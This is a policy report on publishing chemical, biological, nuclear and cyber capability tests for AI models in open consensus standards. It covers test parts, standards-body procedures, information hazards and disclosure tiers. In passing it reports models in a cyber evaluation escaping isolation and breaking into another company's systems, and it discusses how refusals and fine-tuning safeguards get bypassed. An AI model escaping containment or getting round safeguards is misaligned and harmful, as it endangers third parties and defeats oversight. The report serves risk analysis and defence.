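# Publishing Weapons-Relevant AI Test Methods in Open Consensus Standards

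## What a capability test contains and how consensus standards are made

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. The evaluations discussed here measure how far a model could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon or carry out a cyberattack. A consensus standard is a document that interested parties agree on under the rules of a standards body, which then publishes it, free or for sale. Engineers use these standards so that laboratories testing the same product can compare results, and a shared standard could do the same for capability evaluations. But anyone can obtain a published standard, and some details of a weapons-related test could help an attacker. The risk depends on what the test contains and on who sees the standard before and after publication.

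Developers run these tests mainly to decide what to do with a model before release. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published safety frameworks that name, in advance, capabilities too dangerous to release without safeguards, such as the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to create and deploy a weapon. Developers use the tests to find out whether a model has reached that level, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers. Governments test models to learn what a new one adds to the tools an attacker already has.

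### Kinds of test

The cheapest kind of test is the question set, or benchmark. Two that developers commonly use are LAB-Bench, on practical biology research, and WMDP, whose questions serve as a proxy for knowledge that a malicious actor might want. A computer can run and mark most benchmarks within days. In a long task, the model works through many steps with tools, such as writing and running code until a program works, and the tester scores the result. In expert probing, or red teaming, specialists try to extract dangerous help from the model. This takes longer but, unlike a fixed list of questions, lets the specialists follow up on the model's answers.

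In a human uplift study, researchers split volunteers into two groups, give one the model and the other ordinary resources such as the internet, and compare how well they do. The results can depend heavily on what the volunteers have to produce. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a 153-person trial of physical laboratory work, which found that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether participants completed the whole sequence of steps.

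For cyberattacks, the nearest equivalent is a cyber range, an isolated network where a model can carry out attacks without touching real systems. Testers also use "capture the flag" puzzles, which are smaller and cover only parts of a real attack. The isolation can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had found a way onto the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A written method for a cyber range would therefore have to cover containment as well as scoring.

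The Frontier Model Forum describes a rough order for using these tests. If a new model scores consistently lower on benchmarks than one its developer already considers safe, the developer may not need to test further. Otherwise, the developer tests for specific bottlenecks, such as hands-on laboratory technique, where experts believe a lack of skill holds attackers back. This takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. If the model clears every bottleneck, the developer simulates a large part of the threat, often with an uplift study, which costs too much to repeat for every release.

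### The parts of a test

A question set is the easiest kind of capability test to break into parts, though most of those parts also appear in the other kinds. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for what developers should report about chemical and biological benchmarks, which shows how many decisions go into a single score.

A capability test starts with a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they are trying to do, and which missing ability the AI might supply. In one worked example from McCaslin and colleagues, the attacker is a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. The test items are questions or tasks, each with an answer key or, for open-ended replies, a rubric listing what a good reply must contain. Graders may be experts or another AI model, and either can be wrong, so the developer should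 report how often graders agree.

Elicitation covers the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing effort that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. Test scores can easily be falsely reassuring, because a model with its normal safety training may refuse a question that it could answer, and an attacker might get round the refusal. Some developers therefore keep a version that refuses less, for testing only. Developers also have to guess how much effort a realistic attacker would make, and the guess goes out of date as people find better techniques after release.

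A human baseline gives the score a point of comparison. It depends on whom the testers recruit, how much time these people get, whether they may look things up and whether they are paid to try hard. The scoring rule turns marked answers into a number, such as the average over several runs or the result of the best run. The last component is the decision threshold, the score at which the developer draws a conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues distinguish a score that "rules in" a capability from one that "rules out" a capability, and want developers to set both before they run the test.

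Take an invented test of 300 questions on laboratory troubleshooting, with nothing hazardous in it. All the figures below are made up.

| Part | In the 300-question test |
| --- | --- |
| Threat model | A person with a science degree and no laboratory experience, who gets stuck when an experiment fails and has no expert to ask |
| Test items | 300 short accounts of ordinary experiments that went wrong, such as a yeast culture that stopped growing; each asks for the likeliest cause and a remedy |
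| Answer key and rubric | For every item, a sample answer and the points that a correct reply must include |
| Elicitation | A version of the model with reduced refusals, web search, two weeks of work on prompts, five complete runs |
| Human baseline | 40 laboratory scientists with web access, answering 30 questions each; they average 60% |
| Scoring rule | One point for a reply that includes every rubric point, otherwise none; the score is the average share correct over the five runs |
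| Decision threshold | A score clearly below 60% rules out expert-level troubleshooting; any other score leads to harder tests |

"Clearly below" needs a number too. Suppose the 300 questions are a random sample of all the troubleshooting questions one might ask. Then the standard error of a score *p* is at most √(*p*(1 − *p*)/300). For a model that scores 52% this comes to about 2.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 46% to 58% and the developer can rule the capability out. At 57% the interval reaches almost 63%, and the developer can't. With only 48 questions, the length of another test that McCaslin and colleagues use as an illustration, a score of 52% would be compatible with anything from 38% to 66%. (The scientists' 60% has an error of its own, which makes matters somewhat worse.)

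Changing any one of these parts can change the result. When OpenAI tested its o3 model on ProtocolQA, a public benchmark about laboratory protocols, it replaced the multiple-choice format with open-ended questions to make the test harder and more realistic. That may well have been an improvement, but it means OpenAI's score can't be compared with scores on the original version. The Frontier Model Forum reports that, more generally, developers implement and score the same benchmark differently on their own infrastructure. To make scores comparable, a standard would have to specify most of the items in the right-hand column of the table, or at least make every tester use the same undisclosed version of them.

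### How a consensus standard comes about

The main international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain, ANSI in the United States and SAC in China. Its European counterpart, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, dates from 2021. In these bodies, consensus means general agreement with no sustained opposition on important points, but not necessarily unanimity.

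A standard starts as a proposal, usually from a national body, and the committee's members vote on whether to take it up. Singapore proposed one for testing generative AI systems, now numbered ISO/IEC 42119-8. Outsiders could see it at this first stage because BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* sets out the scope and reasoning on a public web page with a comment form.

If the vote succeeds, a working group of experts from the national bodies writes the text. In late 2024, the leaders of SC 42's groups came from eleven countries, including the United States, China, Japan, France and South Africa (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). Successive drafts go to the national bodies, which consult their own committees. The British committee follows both SC 42 and JTC 21, and BSI's *ART/1* page lists the stages a document passes through: proposal, drafting, public comment, comment resolution, approval and publication.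 Much of the work is in comment resolution, because the drafters must address the objections they receive.

Then the members vote. Under ISO's rules, a full international standard needs approval from two thirds of the participating members who vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. A technical specification, a lighter document for fields that are still developing, needs only the two thirds. After publication, members review a standard at least every five years and a specification every three, and confirm, revise or withdraw it. Revision can be slow. SC 42 approved a revision of its 2021 report on AI use cases in October 2021, but BSI lists the 2021 edition as withdrawn only from April 2024, two and a half years later. Most benchmarks for frontier models become too easy to be useful in that time.

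### Why openness is a rule, and why the price is no protection

An international standard gets part of its standing from wide circulation. In 2000 the World Trade Organization's committee on technical barriers to trade adopted six principles for international standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to the needs of developing countries. Transparency means that a standards body makes its work programme, proposals and final results easily accessible to interested parties, at least in all WTO member countries, and gives them adequate time to comment in writing. Openness means that the relevant bodies of all those countries can take part at every stage without discrimination. WTO members are supposed to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so these principles keep a few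 countries or companies from writing everyone's rules.

The same principles would spread a hazardous test item widely. Smart Cities World's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems* reported that SC 42's plenary meeting in Singapore in April 2026 was to bring together more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts, including delegations from the United States, Britain and China. SC 42's working documents require a login, but ISO lists dozens of other committees that can read them, including those for cinematography and for lifts and escalators, and 25 outside organisations with liaison status. The login keeps out the public, but nobody vets the participants as a government would vet people before showing them material on biological weapons, and it is hard to see how an open committee could. If the 300-question test did contain something dangerous, people in many countries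 would have it well before anyone voted on publication.

Drafts also go on sale. A 34-page draft of ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, a specification that gives an overview of how to test AI systems, was available from a commercial retailer on 26 May 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025). Voting ran from 9 June to 4 August, by the dates on the cover of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025). The finished text came out in November, almost six months after the public could buy the draft.

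The finished text costs 159 Swiss francs from ISO (2025). The price raises money for the standards bodies, but it doesn't work as an access control, which would have to depend on who the reader is. The seller checks only that the customer has paid, doesn't ask why they want the document, and can't recall a copy afterwards. The price also deters a curious student more than a group planning an attack. Standards bodies sometimes drop the charge altogether. In April 2023, SC 42 supported a request to make its standard on AI terminology free.

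### What exists in 2026

The public listings of SC 42 and JTC 21 show no consensus standard, published or in draft, that contains a test method for chemical, biological, nuclear or offensive-cyber capabilities. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet on Luxembourg's official standards portal, reports that in July 2026 SC 42 had 44 published standards and 48 in development, while JTC 21 had 18 and 35. The titles cover topics such as data quality, bias, management systems, logging and human oversight. The sheet names only the major titles, and other bodies, including IEEE, ITU and ETSI, also have AI programmes, so a minor project on such tests could exist.

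The closest work is SC 42's series on testing AI, whose Part 2 is the overview already mentioned. ISO (2025) lists Part 3, on verification and validation, as "under publication" and dates the edition to October 2025. Part 7 will give guidance on red teaming for all types of AI system. Its scope, as published by Serbia's standards institute (ISS, *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*), covers planning, carrying out and documenting a red-teaming exercise and does not mention weapons.

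Part 8 is the most relevant because it covers generative AI that takes text and returns text, and it treats safety as part of quality. ISO lists it as an approved project with a working-group draft. Its proposers chose to describe objectives and leave out quantitative detail, such as a minimum number of prompts. They also excluded cybersecurity penetration testing in the wider sense. A developer with the 300-question test could presumably comply fully with Part 8 and still choose any items, baseline and threshold.

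JTC 21 is working on standards for the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which it has requested them, including risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity, and says that current work concerns "high-risk" AI systems. General-purpose models, the kind that capability evaluations target, come under a voluntary code of practice instead. In October 2025, the committee's parent bodies adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures to speed up delivery. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), a draft that went out to national members in May 2026, contains cybersecurity specifications for AI systems. It concerns the security of the AI system itself, whereas an offensive-cyber evaluation measures what a model can do to other people's systems.

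Some documents come closer to capability evaluation, but they are not consensus standards. NIST, the US national standards institute, houses the government's AI testing centre, CAISI (renamed CAISSI by October 2026). In January 2026 the centre released NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks, with practices for choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments from anyone until 31 March, as a standards committee might, but NIST decides what to do with the comments, does not plan to publish them and holds no ballot. A second NIST draft, AI 200-2, gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations, as ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains, and so moves away from a single common test. Comments on it closed on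 6 October.

The Frontier Model Forum's report is an industry paper that openly discusses types of biological and cyber tests and good practice for them. It presents the views of companies that have an interest in how others judge their models. *STREAM* is still a proposal by researchers, although its full title includes the word "standard" and 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society commented on it. Any of these texts could later contribute to a consensus standard. A ballot of national bodies would add legal and commercial weight. Regulators can cite the resulting standard, and in the EU a company that follows a standard the Commission has accepted and listed is presumed to comply with the law.

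## Which parts of a test are dangerous to publish

A standards body can publish some parts of a test and withhold others. An attacker could learn a lot from an answer key but almost nothing from a rule for averaging scores, so a committee could publish the rule and withhold the key. To make this decision for every part, the committee has to work out in advance how each one would help an attacker.

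### How publication could help an attacker

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. According to *Types of information hazards*, an online summary of the typology, an attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent idea or fact that people may already know.

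The most direct danger is that a test can give attackers knowledge they lack. Testers look for questions that a search engine can't easily answer and ask experts to write the correct answers. If the subject is weapons, the answer key is a collection of hard-to-find facts that specialists have already checked.

A test can also show an attacker which obstacles matter most, because developers write questions about the bottlenecks in an attack. Someone who sees 300 questions about one stage of a process and none about another learns which stage to seek help with. Risk estimates can have the same effect. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute (later CAISI), gives an example for cyberattacks. If a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time, the attacker can carry out 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times as many attacks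 in the same period, so the estimated harm rises by a quarter. The draft acknowledges that real effects are unlikely to be this simple. The formula is harmless, but a table of such estimates for real tasks would show criminals which parts of their work to automate first.

Publishing a test can also draw attention to a dangerous idea. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) discusses a case in which scientists assembled a poxvirus from synthetic DNA and published their methods. Press coverage then spelled out the implications, spreading true information that someone might use to cause harm. Esvelt did not settle whether the benefits of the work justified the risks. A consensus standard could attract similar coverage. If a standards body announced a test for a particular route to a weapon, readers could infer that experts from many countries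 considered that route realistic.

Finally, results can show which model would help an attacker most. The standard would contain no results, but its reporting rules would determine which ones developers publish. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, advises developers not to draw undue attention to especially vulnerable models, meaning those that are good at producing harmful information and have inadequate safeguards. Publicly ranking models by their scores on a weapons test would draw that kind of attention.

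A hazardous detail need not always stay secret, since it may also help people who work on defence. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) used three episodes from pathogen research to argue that existing security approaches in biology handle dangerous information badly. They recommend that researchers anticipate the hazard before doing the work, consider how much the information would help good and bad actors, and release it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones. Anticipating the hazard would be especially hard for a standards committee, because its drafts circulate so widely that it would have to sort the material before anyone put it into a working document.

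### Contamination is a separate problem

Testers also keep questions secret so that models can't memorise the answers, which matters as much for questions about yeast as for questions about weapons. If the questions and answers are on the internet, developers may collect them as training data, and the next model may remember them. Suppose a model can answer 52% of the questions in the 300-question test without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to 60 of them. Its expected score is then 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 52%, or about 62%. Its developer can no longer rule out expert-level troubleshooting, although the model is no better at it.

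Keeping the test itself off the internet may not be enough. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that models can also learn from public write-ups of hacking puzzles and descriptions of old security flaws, and that a model with internet access can look these up during the test. It suggests using private data, holding question sets back from training, and respecting canary strings, which are markers that let developers recognise test data and exclude it from training.

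Contamination and information hazards call for different remedies. Testers can fix contamination by writing new questions, and they can publish all the old ones once they retire them. But a dangerous answer stays dangerous after the test is retired. Preventing contamination also requires keeping questions away from whoever trains the models, while a developer may be one of the few parties with a good reason to see hazardous questions. A committee that withholds test items "for security" should therefore say which problem it is trying to prevent. If it is only contamination, keeping the items secret for two or three years will probably be enough.

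### Sorting the 300-question test

If the 300-question test used the failures that most often stop people from making a biological weapon instead of ordinary laboratory failures, it would still have the same seven parts, but its developers would have to decide who may see each one. Two documents offer guidance on that decision.

The Frontier Model Forum published its tiers, which cover only biology, in March 2025 after discussions with experts and among its member firms. Tier 1 is for the public. Tier 2 is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers, trusted researchers and key suppliers. Tier 3 is for the few parties responsible for safeguarding the model, such as its developer and, where appropriate, a government agency. The Forum says developers should share something more widely only when they are highly confident that it won't create a hazard.

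The U.S. AI Safety Institute's voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-1, is a second draft from January 2025, with separate appendices for chemical and biological misuse and for cyber misuse. In December 2025, the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert still listed it as "in consultation" on its page *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, where the last event was the close of comments on 15 March 2025. The draft's lists of what to share are therefore proposals that NIST may never have adopted.

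| Part of the dangerous version | Frontier Model Forum | U.S. AI Safety Institute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat model | Research question and general field public; the full threat model for trusted networks, or mostly private if the potential harm is very great | Framework and broad types of attacker public; limited sharing for detailed scenarios, named pathogens and routes to harm |
| Test items | One example public, without hazardous details; the private question set only for developers, evaluators and security agencies | A representative subset in the developer's records; release depends on how sensitive the items are |
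| Answer key and rubric | No separate entry; presumably part of the private question set | Rubrics for expert probing may go into public reports; limited sharing for specific steps towards an attack |
| Elicitation | Trusted networks; possibly public at the level of hours spent and general principles | Tools, number of runs and model settings may go into public reports |
| Human baseline | Public | Experts' backgrounds, time allowed and instructions may go into public reports |
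| Scoring rule | Public, except for details that specify abilities useful for misuse | General approach to measuring risk public |
| Decision threshold | No entry; overall risk level public | No entry; limited sharing for risk estimates of specific scenarios |

The two documents are mostly consistent on the threat model. "A person with a science degree and no laboratory experience" is a broad type of attacker, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute publishes three such profiles, including a lone actor with limited expertise. A published version of the dangerous test would have to omit the rest of the scenario: the pathogen, the route to obtaining it and the step at which the attacker gets stuck. There is some inconsistency, because the draft's main text encourages developers to share threat profiles with the industry and the public to build a joint knowledge base. A footnote makes an exception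 for classified or highly sensitive information.

The answer key is the most dangerous part, and neither document puts it in a separate category. In its advice on expert probing, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that developers can publish the rubric experts use to judge a model's replies. That is sensible for a rubric with headings such as "accuracy" and "completeness". But the rubrics in the 300-question test list every point that a correct reply must include, so the rubric for a question about how to overcome an obstacle to making a weapon contains the solution.

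Removing a pathogen's name from the public example question, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends, may also achieve less than it seems, because an expert can often recognise the organism from the rest of the description. If everything that might identify it is deleted, readers can't judge how hard the question is, which was a main reason for showing them an example.

### The disagreement over elicitation

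Many of the experts whom the Frontier Model Forum consulted wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods, but there wasn't enough agreement to put this in Tier 1. Those in favour can argue that nobody can interpret or reproduce a score without knowing how hard the testers tried. The argument against is that attackers could use the same methods and would also learn which capabilities to look for. The brief's compromise is to publish the amount of effort and high-level principles, such as the use of tools. A public report on the 300-question test could mention web search, two weeks of work on prompts and five runs, but leave out the prompts themselves.

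The danger of publishing an elicitation method depends largely on its purpose. Some methods make a model perform better at any task, for example by giving it more time or better software. Developers of ordinary products use these too, and describing them seems unlikely to help an attacker much. Other methods get a model to answer questions that it would normally refuse, and instructions for those are directly useful to an attacker. If the developer tests a version that refuses less, as in the 300-question example, the testers don't need a method for getting round refusals, so none can leak. A standard could require such a version and then allow developers to publish more of their elicitation methods.

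That solution works less well for fine-tuning, where testers train the model further on relevant data. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) describes an academic group that left certain viral genomes out of the training data for an open-source biological model. Within a few weeks, other scientists largely undid the precaution by fine-tuning the model on a set of viral genomes. Anyone who can download a model can repeat a published fine-tuning method on it. The Frontier Model Forum accordingly keeps the specific training data that improves a model's biological performance in Tier 3, but notes that developers may wish to say publicly what they excluded.

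### The safest parts mean little alone

The human baseline, the scoring rule and the decision threshold are much safer to publish. Knowing that 40 scientists averaged 60% would hardly help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum sees little risk in publishing human performance, which it considers important for interpreting a model's score.

By early 2024, two developers had published how they would judge the results of their biological-risk tests, but not the questions or tasks. Pannu and colleagues surveyed what twelve developers had made public about such tests by 15 March of that year. Six had published nothing, four had published brief statements, and only Anthropic and OpenAI had described their approach in detail. Under Anthropic's published threshold, the company would consult experts if its model made people without expert knowledge over 25% more accurate on a set of weapons-related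 questions than Google alone did. OpenAI had defined four levels of risk, and it gave information hazards as one of its reasons for not publishing its questions and tasks.

But outsiders couldn't tell how serious an improvement of 25% was, because they didn't know the questions. The threshold might have been far too low if the questions were easy, or dangerously high if they covered the hardest steps of an attack. The baseline, scoring rule and threshold are harmless to publish largely because they reveal so little about the task, so a standard that printed only those parts would have the same weakness.

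### Results can change what is safe to release

The Frontier Model Forum's brief puts an asterisk on 8 of the 18 kinds of information in its tiers, to show that the right tier may depend on what the test finds. For example, under the brief's guidance, developers should normally name the models they tested, but should withhold a model's name if the test reveals an exploitable weakness in it that could significantly increase biological risk. There is an exception for models that are already public, because outside security experts may be able to reduce the danger once they know about it.

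Some experts argue that when a developer claims a model *cannot* do something dangerous, the developer should reveal more about every part of the test. The result suggests that there is less to hide, and outsiders have good reason to check the claim. When a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer might publish little beyond the overall level of risk.

The first half of this argument is weaker than it looks for a standard that many developers share. A negative result shows only that the tested model couldn't help with the 300 questions. The answer key is still just as useful to a human reader, and the next model may do better. A negative result therefore makes it safer to release details about the tested model, such as transcripts of its failed attempts, but not the shared questions.

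A standards committee also has to write its reporting rules before there are any results, so it would need conditional rules such as "publish the breakdown by topic unless the model exceeds the threshold", rather than a fixed list of public and private parts. If every developer follows that rule, a missing breakdown reveals a high score. That may be acceptable, since the Frontier Model Forum wants developers to publish the general level of risk anyway. The omission still hides which topics the model helps with most.

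Such breakdowns show why details need to be judged in combination as well as individually. Suppose the 300 questions cover ten topics with 30 questions each. An attacker learns very little from an overall score of 52%, but scores of 90% on one topic and 20% on another show which parts of the work to give to the model and which to give to a human expert. With 30 questions per topic, the standard error at 90% is about 5.5 percentage points, so chance can't explain a gap of 70 points. The table of scores by topic is therefore harmful to publish, even though the topic names and the total score may each be harmless alone. The U.S. AI Safety Institute likewise asks developers to consider how someone might combine several pieces of information to cause harm.

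Some results become safer to publish over time. The Frontier Model Forum allows wider release of details about a specific weakness in a model once the developer has fixed it, or after a preset period such as 12 months. This makes sense for a model that runs on the developer's own servers. If people have already downloaded the model, the developer can't fix their copies, and the weakness will be just as usable a year later.

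### The draft that asks for a reproducible record

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft also calls for reproducible evaluations. Developers should document each method "in enough detail to reproduce it", including the prompts, the model's settings and any AI graders, and should keep a representative subset of the data. They should then share at least this much detail, "as appropriate", with others in the AI supply chain, including other developers and companies that build on the model. Elsewhere, the draft includes academics, users and the public in that chain. But its chemical and biological appendix advises caution about detailed scenarios, specific pathogens and routes to harm, which could easily appear in those prompts and data.

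Strictly speaking, there's no contradiction, because a developer can keep the full documentation as an internal record and show sensitive details only to national security authorities. Its public reports should disclose as much about its data and methods as possible without creating risks to public safety.

For a published standard, the difficulty then becomes deciding who can read the full record. The standard could openly require that record and specify its format, since a heading such as "prompts used" contains no prompts. But another laboratory can repeat the test only if someone gives it the full record, and a developer can't tell from "as appropriate" whether a university in another country qualifies. Under the chemical and biological appendix, developers decide this case by case and may consult the US government, so two careful developers could give the same laboratory different answers.

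### Nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber tests

Test developers have the least choice about what to publish when a test covers nuclear weapons, because US law can classify information about these weapons from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. A private group might not be allowed to write a realistic answer key, let alone decide who should see it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft mentions nuclear weapons as a possible misuse but has no nuclear appendix.

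A test made up entirely of public facts can be more dangerous than any of its sources. Much of the relevant knowledge in biology and chemistry is public but scattered over many papers and textbooks. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security noted in its comments on the draft, *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), that information and protocols exist even for some pathogens that have died out in nature. An attacker still needs practical laboratory skill, which is hard to get from reading, and has to find the right pieces in the literature, reject the wrong ones and put the rest together. Test writers do part of this work on the literature when they search it, decide what is correct and arrange it by difficulty.

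Biological tests call for more caution than chemical tests of equal detail, at least when the pathogen can spread between people, because it could start an epidemic, whereas a chemical attack harms those exposed to it. The Frontier Model Forum likewise ties disclosure to severity, and for the gravest threats it would keep full threat models mostly private, even within trusted networks.

Laboratory tests also create hazardous information. If testers did nearly the same work as an attacker, their notes would show what failed and how they solved it. The draft guidance already favored safer substitutes, but the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security warned that such tests on pathogens could produce "misuse roadmaps" and wanted the guidance to advise developers outright against running them.

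In cybersecurity, how long a test item stays dangerous depends on where the flaw comes from. If a task uses an undiscovered flaw in real software, anyone who reads it can attack any system that runs that software. After the maker issues a patch, the danger falls only gradually, because organisations are slow to install patches and many old systems can no longer receive them, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute points out. If the testers planted the flaw in software they wrote themselves, it exists nowhere else, so a leak compromises only the test. Attack techniques stay dangerous longer, because a method for getting from one machine to the rest of a network may work on many networks and still work after any number of patches.

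The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, has a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. It has published how many steps different models complete, which lets readers compare models without having the network. Naming the stages of an attack in general terms also does little harm, because defenders have long published lists of attackers' tactics. The layout of the network, the planted flaws and the working solution are better kept private, mostly because a future model could memorise the route. Records of successful runs may be more dangerous than the test, because a capable model might find a technique that its testers hadn't thought of and that also works on real networks.

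These differences affect the U.S. AI Safety Institute's advice on risk estimates. It puts estimates for specific chemical and biological scenarios on the list for limited sharing. For cyberattacks, it suggests that developers publish their full process and estimates where possible, so that security researchers can correct the assumptions. A single disclosure rule for all four domains would either reveal too much about biology or withhold useful information from people who defend computer networks.

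### The case against secrecy

Critics of secrecy can point out that most of the facts are already public. Pannu and colleagues reprint a list of obstacles to making biological weapons that the US National Academies identified in 2018, and match them with AI developments that might remove them. The draft from the U.S. AI Safety Institute includes a public table of dangerous capabilities. If a government institute can publish these categories, a standard can presumably repeat them. Pannu and colleagues also observe that restricting scientific information raises serious practical and legal difficulties, so secrecy may fail even where it would be justified.

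The argument that the information is already available is good for broad categories but much weaker for answer keys. If a search engine could supply every answer in the 300-question test, publishing the key would do little harm, but the test would also reveal little about what a model adds. The more a test measures help that people can't get elsewhere, the more useful its answers are to an attacker. Some tests may instead measure how quickly a model finds and combines easy facts, but a finished answer key still saves the reader that work.

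Secrecy also protects bad tests. Suppose a model could answer 62% of a test's 300 questions but refuses 15% of them, and the testers count each refusal as a wrong answer. If refusals fall evenly across easy and hard questions, the model scores about 53%. The 95% interval runs from 47% to 58%, so the developer rules out a capability that the model has. An outsider who sees only the score can't detect the mistake. Publishing the refusal rate would expose it without revealing anything about weapons. Developers who keep whole tests secret withhold many such harmless details, and they may prefer this because outsiders can't criticise a test they can't examine.

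Defenders can't prepare for a capability they haven't heard of. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system modelled loosely on how security researchers report software flaws. Whoever discovers a dangerous capability tells a coordinator, who passes important reports to government agencies, companies and others able to respond, so that they have as much time as possible to act before the public finds out. This would give defenders the information they need without publication, at least for a while.

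Sharing information only with vetted defenders works best where there are few enough of them to find. A coordinator could probably reach the main public health agencies and the companies that make synthetic DNA. In cybersecurity, the defenders include every organisation that runs a network and many volunteers who maintain free software. No coordinator can vet them all, so the case for telling everyone is stronger there, especially once a patch exists.

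A withheld test is also a target for theft, because it collects facts from hundreds of papers in one file, in order and with the errors removed. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked NIST to require proper cybersecurity for such "highly concentrated sensitive information" and for any platform that developers use to share it. If several developers and governments hold copies of the dangerous 300-question test, an attacker needs to break into only one of their systems to get it.

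## Replacing dangerous tasks with harmless ones

A standards body would have nothing to withhold if testers could measure dangerous abilities with harmless tasks. The original 300-question test takes this approach. Someone who can work out why a yeast culture stopped growing can probably also solve some of the laboratory problems that hold attackers back. Because the questions are harmless, a committee could print the whole test, including the answer key. How well the score would measure weapons-related ability depends on how closely the harmless task resembles the dangerous one.

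### Five ways a test can relate to misuse

In an appendix to NIST AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute sorts tests by how they relate to the misuse they are meant to predict. In a close match, testers do essentially what an attacker would do, but with permission and under controlled conditions. A safe proxy task removes the danger but still requires nearly the same abilities. A subtask is a single step of the misuse. Some tests only require similar skills, and others are much easier than the misuse.

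| Relation | Example from the draft | A high score suggests | A low score suggests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close match | An authorised attack on a real computer system | The model can do this kind of harm | It can't, at least with the tools and effort the testers used |
| Safe proxy | Helping someone make a harmless biological agent that resembles a dangerous one | The model could probably help with the dangerous one, if both really need the same abilities | It probably couldn't, on the same condition |
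| Subtask | Novices using the model for one especially difficult laboratory step | One obstacle is gone, but others may remain | The whole task will probably fail, unless there is a way round that step |
| Similar capability | Harmless laboratory work with the model's help | Some danger, if the skills are close enough | Some reassurance, if the skills are close enough |
| Simpler task | Finding security flaws in short pieces of code | Very little | The model probably can't do the harder, dangerous task |

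The draft spells out only some of these inferences, mainly the ones from low scores on subtasks and simpler tasks. The rest follow from the definitions.

Subtasks are much better at ruling a capability out than at ruling it in. Suppose an attack has five steps and a person using the model succeeds at each with a probability of 90%. If the steps are independent, the person completes all five only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. If one step succeeds only 5% of the time, the whole attack can't succeed more often than that, however easy the other four are. (An attacker who can buy the product of the difficult step, or hire someone to do it, escapes this limit.)

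Simpler tasks can only rule out a capability, and they no longer do this well for the strongest models. The U.S. AI Safety Institute noted in January 2025 that leading models often matched human experts on the simpler tasks in chemistry and biology, except for designing chemical or biological agents and testing them on a computer. For other work in these fields, it prefers safe proxies, followed by subtasks and tasks that need similar skills.

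Cybersecurity tests already use planted flaws as safe proxies, but the conditions around a real flaw are harder to imitate. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a coding model that anyone can download, acknowledges that the company's hacking tasks lack the security controls and human defenders of a real corporate network.

### Two question sets: WMDP and DualChem

The best-known attempt to publish a whole test in this field is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), from 2024. It has multiple-choice questions with four options each, including 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. The questions are meant to test knowledge that someone would need before, or alongside, the dangerous knowledge itself. Domain experts wrote them and at least two experts from different organisations checked them, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *Evaluating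 the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) explains that the developers removed sensitive information before release.

Current models answer most WMDP questions correctly, but not all. Krishna and colleagues reported 84% on biology and 66% on chemistry for Amazon's model in 2025. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists chemistry scores from 58.6% to 78.2%, with GLM-5.3 the highest. Guessing would give 25%, so if a model either knows an answer or picks at random, a score of 78.2% means it knows about 71% of the answers. The 95% margin of error on 408 questions is about 4 percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish GLM-5.3 from Kimi K3, which scored 77%.

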